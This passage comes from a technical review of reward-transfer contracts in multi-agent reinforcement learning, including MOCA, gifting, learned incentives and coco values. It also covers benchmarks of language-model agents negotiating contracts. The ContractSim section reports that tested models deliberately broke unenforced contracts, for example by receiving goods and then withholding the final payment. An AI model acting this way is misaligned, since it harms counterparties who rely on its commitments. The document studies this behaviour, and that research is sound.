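Suppose seven cars can save the ambulance 10 steps by each waiting 10 steps longer. The ambulance gains 1,000 and the cars lose 70 in total, so welfare rises by 930. But every car is worse off, so none would agree to wait without compensation. Under the contract, the ambulance pays each car in proportion to how far behind it the car is when the ambulance reaches the merge. A car that is still in front pays the ambulance at the same rate.

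MOCA, vanilla contracting and joint training performed similarly in this game, and both contracting methods clearly beat separate training. Christoffersen and colleagues attribute this to the game's simplicity. It has fewer variables than Harvest or Cleanup, and agents can more easily learn how to respond to a contract.

The ambulance's time accounts for most of the welfare in this game, so high welfare is little evidence that the cars received fair compensation. An episode ends if cars crash, and because every step brings penalties, an early crash would improve the score. The researchers assumed that separate controllers prevent collisions, so a reimplementation without those controllers needs a penalty for crashing.

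### Why contracts can beat the central controller

Joint training is supposed to show the highest welfare the agents could achieve. Contracts only transfer reward between agents, so a central controller could copy every action of the contracting agents and get the same welfare. If joint training scores lower than contracting, it has failed to find the best policy.

Christoffersen and colleagues blame the number of joint actions, which reaches almost 17 million for eight agents with eight possible actions each. The controller had a larger neural network than the individual agents, with two layers of 256 units instead of 64, but it still had to explore those joint actions.

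The eight-agent Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a controller can get stuck. When one agent cooperates, welfare is 63, and changing any single agent's move lowers it. Adding a second cooperator would reduce welfare to 54, and removing the only one would reduce it to 8. To reach 64, the controller must change seven moves at once.

The controller also learns from the sum of everyone's rewards. If eight agents' rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, the sum is about 2.8 times as noisy as one agent's reward, which makes it harder to tell whether an action helped. An agent that learns from its own reward doesn't have this problem, and a good contract makes that reward a better guide to what benefits the group.

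Matching joint training is therefore weak evidence of being near the optimum. A more useful measure is the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieve:

$$\frac{W - W_{\text{separate}}}{W^* - W_{\text{separate}}}$$

Suppose separate training gives welfare of 100, joint training 300 and MOCA 360. If 300 were the optimum, MOCA would have achieved 130% of the possible improvement, which is impossible. If the optimum is 700, MOCA has achieved 43%.

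In Harvest and Cleanup, nobody can calculate $W^*$ exactly, but a designer can bound it. The best result from any method is a lower bound, and so is the result of a hand-written policy that assigns some agents to clean. The maximum number of apples that could grow is an upper bound. Training the agents separately while rewarding each with the group's total would also help, because they would share the controller's objective without having to search its enormous set of joint actions.

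### How strong the evidence is

Five runs are enough to establish the large differences but not the small ones. The error bars show one standard deviation across runs. If two methods have the same standard deviation, a t-test on five runs each will detect a difference at the 5% level only if their averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. MOCA is also compared with four other methods in 15 combinations of game and group size, which makes 60 comparisons. Even with no real differences, about three would pass such a test by chance. The wide gap between contracting and selfish agents is more reliable than the findings that MOCA "matches" joint training.

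The length of training affects that second comparison most. The paper gives conflicting figures of 5 million and 10 million steps, and an example configuration in the Algorithmic Alignment Lab code uses 15 million. Stopping early most disadvantages the method that learns most slowly, which may be joint training. Training every method until its performance levels off would show whether contracts lead to a better policy or only to a good one sooner.

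Designers who know enough to write a contract by hand could also impose it without a vote. None of the five methods does this, so the results don't show how much of the improvement requires negotiation. Running the games with the best contract imposed from the start would separate the value of the payment from the agents' ability to agree on it.

The results also do not establish exactly why MOCA works better than vanilla contracting. Removing its random practice contracts, frozen play and sampled votes one at a time would show which of them matter.

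The Harvest and Cleanup experiments don't directly test the efficiency theorem, because the agents see only part of the state and choose from a very limited set of contracts. Poor results would not have refuted the theorem, but the good results suggest that contracts can be useful even where its guarantee doesn't apply.

Perhaps the most important gap is that the agents were not tested with partners they hadn't trained with. They may have learned habits that work only with familiar partners. In one run of two-agent Cleanup, agent 1 might learn to eat while agent 2 cleans, and in another run they might do the reverse. If agent 1 from the first run plays with agent 2 from the second, both would go to the apple field and nobody would clean, even if they had signed a good contract. With five saved runs, a researcher could test such pairings without more training. Melting Pot, an evaluation suite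 from DeepMind, tests agents with unfamiliar partners and includes versions of Cleanup and Harvest.

### Checking a successful run

High welfare doesn't prove that a contract caused it. The table gives three hypothetical runs of four-agent Cleanup. In each, the agents remove 400 pieces of waste and eat 300 apples.

| | Offers signed | Average price per piece | Reward to agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Explanation |
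|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 97% | 0.15 | 80, 80, 80, 60 | The others pay agent 4 to clean |
| Run B | 99% | 0.002 | 99.7, 99.7, 99.7, 0.8 | Agent 4 cleans for almost nothing |
| Run C | 4% | 0.15 | 75, 75, 75, 75 | The agents take turns cleaning without a contract |

Welfare is 300 in all three runs, but only run A shows the contract working as intended. The agents do well in run C, but their success isn't evidence that contracts help. In run B, agent 4 may have learned during MOCA's first phase to clean when the price was higher, and never learned to stop when it was very low. Because MOCA freezes the agents' playing policies before negotiation starts, agent 4 can't correct this mistake, and the proposer can take advantage of it.

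A researcher can test whether the agents are in equilibrium by freezing all but one and letting that one continue training on its own reward. If it soon earns much more, the original behaviour was not an equilibrium. In run B, agent 4 would probably leave the river for the apple field. The researcher should repeat the test for every agent, including the proposer. Failing to find an improvement doesn't prove that the agents are in equilibrium, since the training may have missed one.

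How MOCA's agents play after a contract is refused also needs checking. Each should earn about as much as it would with separate training. If they earn much less, responders may accept poor terms, and the improvement from signing looks larger than it is.

### Further tests of contracts

The journal version by Haupt and colleagues covers the same kinds of games, and Christoffersen's thesis on the method also reports higher welfare. Both come from the original team, so neither is an independent replication.

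*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, 2024), from the same university, adapted the approach to agents that use language models to play Minecraft. Preliminary experiments suggested that contracts improved the outcome there too. The system includes a mechanism for judging agents' conduct under a contract, which makes enforcement less certain than applying a formula to exact records of every action.

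More independent evidence comes from *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026). In its version of Cleanup, five agents start out harvesting apples. An outside principal can recruit up to five more agents to clean, and sets a tax on the harvesters' rewards to pay the cleaners. The principal looks for the number of cleaners and the tax that give the group the highest return, as long as no harvester ends up worse off than before and every cleaner gets at least zero.

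The researchers had to train the agents under each combination to evaluate it, so they used a statistical model to predict which combinations were worth trying, and tested 20 in each of five runs. MOCA instead trains one set of agents to respond to many contracts.

The best plan recruited all five cleaners and taxed the harvesters at 4%. The average harvester's return rose 65%, from 30.27 without recruits to 49.96, while the cleaners received only 0.28 each. This resembles the division in the efficiency theorem, where responders get little more than they would without a deal.

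These results suggest that transfers can sustain cleaning among learning agents, but they don't isolate the effect of the contract. The successful group had ten agents instead of five, so some of the improvement may come from the larger group. A comparison with ten agents and no tax would help separate the two effects. Molina Concha and colleagues also had the principal choose the terms for the good of the whole system, so the experiment doesn't test whether a self-interested agent would propose them or whether the others would learn to accept them.

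## Choosing between contracts and other ways of moving reward

A contract needs a proposal stage, a vote, a record of what everyone did and an enforcer that can reduce an agent's reward. Other ways of moving reward do without some of these. Agents can hand over reward as they play, learn which rewards change their partners' behaviour, follow an arbiter's calculation or work for an outside principal.

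### Gifts in a single round

Gifting lets agents hand over some of their reward at each step, with no prior commitment. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that adding gifts to a one-shot game leaves its pure-strategy Nash equilibria unchanged (those in which no agent randomises). If agent $i$ gives away $g_i$, which the other agents share equally, its payoff is

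$$R_i(a) - g_i + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} g_j.$$

Agent $i$ would be better off by $g_i$ if it gave nothing, whatever the others do. So no agent gives anything in equilibrium, and the payoffs are those of the original game. This also holds for randomised strategies, because an agent in equilibrium never plays an action that is always worse than another.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that can give 0 or 1.5 has four options. These are its payoffs if the other agent gives nothing:

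| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, give nothing** | −1 | −3 |
| **Cooperate, give 1.5** | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| **Defect, give nothing** | 0 | −2 |
| **Defect, give 1.5** | −1.5 | −3.5 |

Defecting and giving nothing is best in both columns. If the other agent gives 1.5, every number in the table rises by 1.5 and the ranking stays the same. The contract with a 1.5 fine works because an agent can keep that reward only by cooperating, whereas with gifts it can defect and keep the reward by not giving.

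Christoffersen and colleagues state the result more broadly, writing that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, agents could send gifts after seeing each other's moves, so a gift could depend on whether the recipient had cooperated. But by then a gift only reduces the giver's reward, so a self-interested agent gives nothing. The other agent can foresee this, so it defects.

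### Gifts between agents that remember

Repeated play can give an agent a reason to give reward to another. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated games may have new equilibria in which one agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift.

Take the agent that loses 1 by cleaning a river and brings its neighbour apples worth 1.5. Suppose the neighbour gives it $p$ after each cleaning, and the cleaner stops for good if a gift fails to arrive. By keeping one gift, the neighbour saves $p$ now and loses $1.5 - p$ in every later step. It keeps paying if

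$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(1.5 - p) \ge p, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \gamma \ge \frac{p}{1.5}.$$

A gift of 1.25 requires a discount factor of at least 0.83, well below the usual 0.99. The agents then share the whole gain from cleaning without needing an enforcer.

However, never cleaning and never giving is also an equilibrium, so the agents may not reach the better one. The arrangement also fails if both agents know which step is the last. The neighbour would give nothing in that step, so the cleaner wouldn't clean, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier step. A contract works even in the last step and between agents with no memory.

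### Gifts as a training aid

Gifts can affect learning even if agents eventually stop giving them. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with ten agents in a version of Harvest that has a beam for removing other agents from play. A second beam delivered a gift of 1, split among the agents in range. They compared three rules:

- The giver pays for the gift out of its own reward (zero-sum gifting).
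- Each agent can give away a fixed budget of 40 per episode, at no cost to itself.
- Each agent earns 1 unit of gift budget for every two apples it eats, again at no cost when it gives.

Returns collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500 for agents without gifts, and only zero-sum gifting prevented this. Agents with zero-sum gifting reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the other groups. By the end of training, agents under all three gifting rules had almost stopped giving.

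Much of the benefit came from an unintended effect of the design. Early in training the agents acted largely at random, so they often gave gifts by chance and lost reward whenever another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup believe this taught the agents to remove nearby agents from play. The agents could therefore already aim the removal beam when apples became scarce, and they used it to limit the number of harvesters. When the researchers disabled both beams, every group eventually overharvested, although the zero-sum group did so more slowly. The version of Harvest used to test contracts has no removal beam, so gifting could not help this way in those tests.

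Wang and colleagues tried gifts in Stag Hunt, where the problem is reaching the better of two existing equilibria. Two hunters get 2 each, an agent that forages gets 1, and an agent that hunts alone gets a penalty. With a penalty of 6, hunting pays only if the partner hunts more than 87.5% of the time. The table gives the share of 1,024 training runs in which both agents learned to hunt:

| Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts of 10 |
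|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting was risky and hurt slightly when it wasn't. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts that offset the risk. But in a single simultaneous round, a partner's gift adds as much to the payoff from foraging as to the payoff from hunting, so it can't make hunting the better choice. The improvement must come from how the agents learn. One possibility is that giving away 10 lowers an agent's reward so much that any action without a gift looks good by comparison. An agent that happens to hunt often at first may then strengthen the habit before it learns that foraging is safer. Even with gifts, about four runs in five ended without both agents hunting. By contrast, the efficiency theorem implies that both agents hunt in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of Stag Hunt with contracts.

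### Learned incentives

An ordinary reinforcement learner has trouble discovering that gifts can be useful, because giving reduces its own reward at once, while the recipient changes its behaviour only after several updates, often in later episodes. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addresses this delay with a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). A LIO agent has a policy for acting and a separate incentive function that sets the reward it gives each of the other agents, based on what they do.

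Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and reward one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own reward plus what it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward from the environment, after calculating how its incentives changed the others' policies in step 2.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose agent 1 rewards agent 2 with $c$ for cooperating and $d$ for defecting. Agent 2 normally loses 1 by cooperating, so its update changes its probability of cooperating in proportion to

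$$c - d - 1.$$

Agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 to agent 1 whatever agent 1 does. The calculation in step 4 therefore leads agent 1 to raise $c$ and lower $d$ until agent 2 learns to cooperate. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game.

Another test of LIO used a game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, one agent must pull a lever, which gives it a reward of −1, before the other can leave through a door and collect 10. LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, and close to 8 in a three-agent version where two agents have to pull the lever. Ordinary learners got negative totals, and learners that treated giving reward as another action succeeded only in some runs. In Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean while the other ate nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner reward, and their total approached that of a central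 controller.

In Escape Room, agents counted the full amount they gave away as a loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they counted none of it, in both the convergence proof and the experiment. In Cleanup, the loss had a weight of 0.0001, so an agent that gave its partner 1 counted a loss of only 0.0001. Yang and colleagues explain that a larger weight can drive incentives to zero before they can affect anyone's behaviour. Under a contract, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gets, so the Cleanup result doesn't show that a harvester would learn to reward cleaning if it lost the full amount it gave.

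A LIO agent also makes no promise about its own behaviour. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent defected and rewarded its partner for cooperating. Their total reward was close to −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation, because the LIO agent had no incentive to cooperate. A contract could also have fined the LIO agent for defecting. Recipients can't refuse incentives, so they have no veto if an agent uses rewards to train them into habits that benefit only that agent. Yang and colleagues leave preventing such misuse as an open problem.

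### Side payments from an arbiter

Agents could also skip the negotiation and let an arbiter calculate who should pay whom. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe a formula for two players called the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". It splits a game into one part in which the players have the same interests and another in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

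$$\text{coco}_1 = \max_a \frac{R_1(a) + R_2(a)}{2} + v, \qquad \text{coco}_2 = \max_a \frac{R_1(a) + R_2(a)}{2} - v.$$

Here $v$ is the average payoff player 1 can guarantee itself in a zero-sum game where it receives $(R_1 - R_2)/2$. The two players' values always add up to the highest possible welfare.

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place.

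| Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Profits | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Airport | Beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Beach | Airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach | Beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

The largest half-sum is 340. In the competitive part, vendor 1 tries to maximize the last column and vendor 2 tries to minimize it. Vendor 1 does better at the beach whatever vendor 2 does, and vendor 2's best reply is to go there too, so $v$ is 100. The coco values are 340 + 100 = 440 for vendor 1 and 340 − 100 = 240 for vendor 2. To achieve them, vendor 1 goes to the beach, vendor 2 goes to the airport, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160.

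Under a contract, the division depends on who proposes. Without a deal, both vendors go to the beach, where Vendor 1 earns 300 and Vendor 2 earns 100. With a contract, Vendor 1 would get 580 as proposer and 300 as responder, which averages 440. Choosing the proposer by a fair coin flip therefore gives the same expected division as the coco value in this example.

The two can differ when an agent has a way to harm the other. Suppose agent 2 can dump waste in a river, which would lower its own reward by 1 and its neighbour's by 5. A self-interested agent wouldn't do this, so both rejection values are 0 and no contract is needed. But in the competitive part of the formula, dumping puts agent 2 ahead by $(5 - 1)/2 = 2$. Its coco value is 2 and its neighbour's is −2, so the arbiter would tell the neighbour to pay 2, even though agent 2 would not have dumped the waste. The neighbour would refuse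 if it had a veto. One of Kalai and Kalai's axioms for the coco value is that an additional option should never reduce a player's value, and here the option to dump raises agent 2's value.

Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, extended the coco value to stochastic games with a variant of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Coco-Q keeps an estimate for each agent and every joint action. It treats the estimates in each state as a small one-shot game and uses that game's coco values as the value of reaching the state:

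$$Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \text{coco}_i\big(Q(s', \cdot)\big).$$

Sodomka and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, a guarantee that neither MOCA nor LIO has in general Markov games. But the method covers only two agents and needs both agents' rewards. It replaces the negotiation, but it assumes binding agreements and so still needs an enforcer.

*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Kuhnle, Richley and Perez-Lavin, 2023) extends the approach to more than two agents using the Harsanyi-Shapley value, which equals the coco value when there are two. The value accounts for how well each possible coalition would do against everyone else. In the paper's example, a tall player can reach two bananas alone, or four by standing on a short friend. The tall player's value is 3 and the friend's is 1. With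 a second short friend, the tall player's value rises to 3⅓ and each friend's is ⅓, because the tall player needs only one of them. The number of coalitions grows quickly, reaching 255 for eight agents, and the method also relies on a central computation.

### Contracts from an outside principal

Agents don't have to agree among themselves if a principal outside the game offers each of them payment. The principal can choose terms for the good of the group, but it may need its own money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a principal that can only make positive payments must offer each agent slightly more than 1 to make cooperation the better choice. It would pay just over 2 in total, while the agents' combined payoff before payments rises by only 2. The two-sided fine leads to the same behaviour without anyone paying.

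*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov et al., 2024) does not allow negative payments, so its principal has to bear such costs. The principal also pursues its own reward, so if its decisions affect others, even a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not maximise everyone's welfare.

Payments can restore efficiency in a whole hierarchy if each agent's action affects only itself and the agent directly above it. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. At each step, an agent recommends an action to each agent below it and offers a payment for taking it. The smallest payment that works equals what the recipient would lose by taking the recommended action instead of the one it prefers.

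Three farms lie along a river, each affected only by the farm just upstream. If filtering its waste costs the top farm 2 and benefits the middle farm by 5, the middle farm can pay the top farm 2 to filter and still gain 3. The bottom farm can make a similar offer to the middle one. Scheid and colleagues show that with the best payments, self-interested choices maximise total reward. They also give a learning algorithm whose average loss per step, compared with that optimum, shrinks towards zero. Agents higher up wait until those below have learned to respond before they start exploring. The guarantee assumes that agents don't try to manipulate one another, and it doesn't extend to Cleanup, where one agent's cleaning benefits everyone.

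In the Cleanup study by Molina Concha and colleagues, a tax on harvesters funds the payments to cleaners, so the outside principal needs no money of its own. A statistical model guides the search for good terms by predicting both the group's return and the chance that every agent will be willing to take part. After ten initial trials, the method chooses ten more that should give the most information about the trade-off between return and participation.

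Under the best plan, with five cleaners and a 4% tax, the average harvester's return was 49.96. But the cleaners earned almost nothing, so the average over all ten agents was about 25.1, less than the 30.27 that the original five averaged without cleaners. The plan benefits the harvesters, but whether it is a good use of ten agents depends on what the cleaners could have earned elsewhere.

### When a signed contract is worth the trouble

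| Method | What has to be enforced | What someone must observe | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifting | Nothing beyond the gift itself | Each agent sees whether its partner did its part | Long relationships between agents that remember |
| Learned incentives | Nothing beyond the reward itself | The giver sees others' actions and can predict how they learn | Agents that keep training together |
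| Coco-Q | The joint plan and the side payments | The arbiter sees both agents' rewards | Two agents that accept an arbiter |
| Outside principal | The principal's payments or taxes | The principal sees the actions or results it pays for | One party can set the terms and cover any cost |
| Signed contract | Every transfer in the contract | The enforcer sees whatever the terms refer to | Agents with separate interests that must all consent |

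If one organisation owns all the agents and already knows the remedy, it can build the payment into their rewards without a vote. An organisation that knows the type of remedy but not the right amount can search for that amount, as Molina Concha and colleagues did. Negotiation becomes useful when the agents belong to different owners, each of whom could refuse to take part.

A contract also needs facts that the enforcer can verify. If the enforcer can't tell whether an agent cleaned the river but the neighbour can, repeated gifts may work better, because the neighbour can stop giving when the agent stops cleaning. Gifts may also work better if the agents don't trust anyone to control their rewards. They are a poor substitute for contracts when agents meet only once, know when their last meeting will be, or can't recognise a partner that cheated them before.

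A designer who can use either contracts or gifts should weigh the welfare lost to enforcement against the risk that the agents never start giving. In the river example, cleaning adds 0.5 to welfare at each step. If recording actions and enforcing transfers reduces welfare by 0.1 per step, a contract still leaves a gain of 0.4. Gifts could preserve the full 0.5, so the contract has the higher expected gain if the chance that gifts succeed is below 80%.

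## Contracts between language-model agents

A language model can read the rules of a game and the terms of a contract in its prompt and act on them immediately, whereas a reinforcement learning agent needs many episodes to learn what a contract is worth. A language model can also write its own terms, while the agents in the Cleanup and Harvest experiments could only choose a number. But a model that hasn't been trained on the game may not play close to an equilibrium, and somebody has to interpret a contract written in ordinary language.

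### Early experiments

Yocum and collaborators presented a Minecraft system at a workshop in 2023 in which agents negotiate in plain language. In one game, two players mine ores that are worth different amounts to each of them. In a published transcript, Gizmo could mine iron worth 48 emeralds to it, and Glitch could mine diamonds worth 30. A payment of 9 from Gizmo would have left each with 39. Gizmo first offered 10, Glitch asked for 14, and they settled on 11, which gave Gizmo 37 and Glitch 41.

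In the efficiency theorem, the proposer leaves the other player with only what it would get by rejecting the contract, but Glitch and Gizmo argued about fairness. Glitch also miscalculated when it asked for 14, counting the payment as its own gain without subtracting it from Gizmo's total. The mistake affected only how they divided their combined reward, which was 78 whatever the payment because each player mined the ore it valued more.

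In a Minecraft version of Cleanup, mushrooms regrow only while the river contains little slime. Players did better under each of two negotiated contracts than without a contract. The better contract gave each player a permanent job, while the other wasted time by making them swap jobs regularly.

*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) kept the contract forms that Christoffersen and colleagues had designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods and Harvest, but had GPT-4 agents choose the number in each contract. Code carried out the transfers. Total reward rose from 20 to 60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 60 to 84 in public goods and from 10.3 to 13.7 in Harvest, where the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. The Harvest results are the least certain because each version was run only five times.

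Yan and colleagues also ran Harvest with contracts available to only half the agents. The other half harvested more aggressively in response, and total reward reached only 11.8. The agents with contracts still earned more than those without, but their advantage shrank as the others began to suspect an alliance.

### How CoopEval tests contracts

*CoopEval* compares contracts with other ways of making cooperation worthwhile, using the same models and games throughout. Its four main games are social dilemmas that players would normally face only once:

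| Game | What each player chooses | Payoff if all defect | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (2 players) | Cooperate or defect | 1 each | 2 each |
| Public Goods (3 players) | Contribute to a shared fund or not | 1 each | 1.5 each |
| Traveler's Dilemma (2 players) | A price from 2 to 5, where the lower price takes 2 from the other seller | 2 each | 5 each |
| Trust Game (2 players) | One decides whether to invest more money, the other whether to share the returns | 4 each | 10 each |

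The six models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models three times. The prompts omit the games' names and label the actions A0, A1 and so on, which makes it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer.

Contracting takes four steps:

1. Each model drafts a contract by assigning a whole number to every action. A player that takes an action with a positive number receives that amount from the others in equal shares. A negative number means that it pays them.
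2. The models vote on the drafts and can approve as many as they like. The draft with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. Each model decides whether to sign the winning draft, which takes effect only if all of them sign.
4. The models play the game once, and the software adds the payments.

Suppose the winning draft for the Prisoner's Dilemma assigns a payment of 2 to cooperating and 0 to defecting. In this version of the game, a player normally gains 1 by defecting. Under the contract, a player who defects also forfeits the payment of 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each player gets a payoff of 2.

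The numbers in a contract apply equally to all players, so a model can't write one that charges only its partner for the same action. There is also no signing transfer. Payments always cancel when everyone cooperates, so the model that writes the contract can't take the whole gain the way the proposer does in the basic augmented game.

### Scores with and without contracts

*CoopEval* rescales payoffs so that players get 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate. The table shows the average payoffs in each game on this scale. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players meet new partners who can see their record. The reputation row uses the simpler of two versions. A mediator plays for those who delegate their move to it.

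| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected in nearly every game. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time outside Public Goods. Contracts and mediators worked best overall. Contracts did better than mediators, but almost entirely because of Public Goods. The two were about equal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition beat both in the Trust Game.

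Public Goods is the only one of these games with three players, which may explain the difference. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates is useless if one player does not. Under a good contract, a player should cooperate even if it expects the others to make mistakes.

Scores also varied widely between models. Under contracts, GPT-4o scored 0.45, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would get from universal cooperation. Universal cooperation gives the highest possible total in all four games, so Gemini's partners must have received less than they would have if everyone had cooperated.

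*CoopEval* then simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs become more common. The models themselves did not learn during the simulation, and only the number of copies of each one changed. After 1,000 steps, the scores for contracts, mediators and repetition were all above 0.99, while the score without a mechanism had fallen to 0.02. Contracts therefore have an advantage mainly in groups that include weaker models.

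### A weaker theorem

According to Theorem 1 of *CoopEval*, if a combination of actions $a$ gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium $s^*$ of the original game, then the game with contracts has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players get the payoffs from $a$. The same is true with a mediator. It is also true with repetition or the more detailed version of reputation if the game is likely enough to continue.

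For contracts, the proof uses a draft under which each player that plays its part of $a$ collects $M$ from every other player. When $M$ is large enough, playing that part is the best choice whatever the others do. In the equilibrium, every player proposes this draft, approves only this draft and signs it. If another draft wins, the players refuse to sign and play $s^*$. No player can gain by deviating alone.

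The theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists, whereas the efficiency theorem covers every subgame-perfect equilibrium. *CoopEval* points out that rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium. This is the joint refusal problem described earlier, and it arises here even with two players because both players, including the one that wrote the contract, must sign at the same time.

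Having the players sign in turn would fix that step but not the vote before it. Suppose three players all approve only a draft in which every number is zero. If one switches its vote to a useful draft, the all-zero draft still wins by two votes to one. The players can therefore remain stuck with a worthless contract even though each would sign a better one.

Theorem 1 also allows equilibria that are better than $s^*$ but not the best available. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players who both name a price of 3 get 3 each, more than the 2 they get in the original equilibrium. The theorem supports this outcome just as it supports both players naming 5.

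It also doesn't explain why contracts did better than the alternatives, since it gives the more detailed version of reputation the same guarantee, and that mechanism scored only 0.227. The evidence for contracts in *CoopEval* is how the models behaved.

### When nothing enforces the contract

In *CoopEval*, a model that signs a contract cannot avoid the payments. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that are not enforced. In its benchmark, ContractSim, a customer and a supplier negotiate prices, deliveries and payments in plain language. They then carry out the contract over six payment weeks and five production weeks, which alternate. Ingredients can spoil or arrive in smaller amounts than ordered.

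The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol on 180 prepared contracts, so that poor negotiation would not affect the results. They told each model simply to maximise its own utility and paired it with a program that kept to the contract for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest breach rate, 90%, when it was the customer. It typically received all the goods and then withheld the final payment. Its measured compliance rate was 83%, which is consistent with skipping one payment in six. Its average utility was 366, compared with 344 for a program that complied, so breaching raised its utility by about 6%.

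Suppliers broke contracts less often. Claude Opus 5 broke them in 42% of games and earned 54 on average, compared with 49 for the complying program. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke them in only 16% of games but earned 41, so it would have done better with the program's policy. Random losses prevented even that program from delivering in full in 2.8% of games.

The models broke contracts about as often when they had a 95% chance of being able to fulfil them as when they had a 55% chance, so difficult terms do not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of customer breaches and 56% of supplier breaches as deliberate. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

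Both sides know when the game ends, so self-interested players in equilibrium would not trade at all, for the same reason that gifts fail between agents that know which step is the last. The models did trade, and they usually kept to the contract while they still needed their partner. They stopped dealing with partners that had never fulfilled their side of the contract, although Claude Opus 5 lost about 20 as a supplier before it stopped.

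Automatic enforcement would remove this last-payment problem. In an augmented game, delivery would trigger the payment, so the customer could not withhold it. Outside a simulator, the customer could deposit the final payment with a third party before the last delivery. That would protect the supplier without a court or a judge having to supervise the other ten weeks.

Sajja and colleagues also tried telling the models not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again. The breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models lost much of their utility advantage, and suppliers ended up with much less utility than the complying program. Prompting is therefore a poor substitute for enforcement between competing firms, because the firm that writes the prompt also profits from the breach.

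### Promises, code and judges

ContractSim and *CoopEval* use different games and models, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of enforcement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* provides a closer comparison. In it, pairs of identical models cross a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour at each step. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one of them needs help.

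Without a contract, the players can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but nothing enforces these promises. On average, the six models broke 32% of them, with rates from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before moving. In one version, a model converts the agreement into a list of squares, and code makes the payments. In another, the agreement remains a conversation, and a judge model rereads the conversation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covers the move.

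With contracts in code, average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a contract in code, and 46% with a contract in natural language.

The judge does not seem to be the cause. The researchers found it highly accurate, and both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game. The players needed 4, so they still had to trade. Under natural-language contracts, they proposed fewer than half as many additional trades as under contracts that listed the squares. When they turned a trade down, they nearly always said their contract already covered what they needed. The models apparently overestimated what they had agreed, a mistake that is easier to notice with an explicit list.

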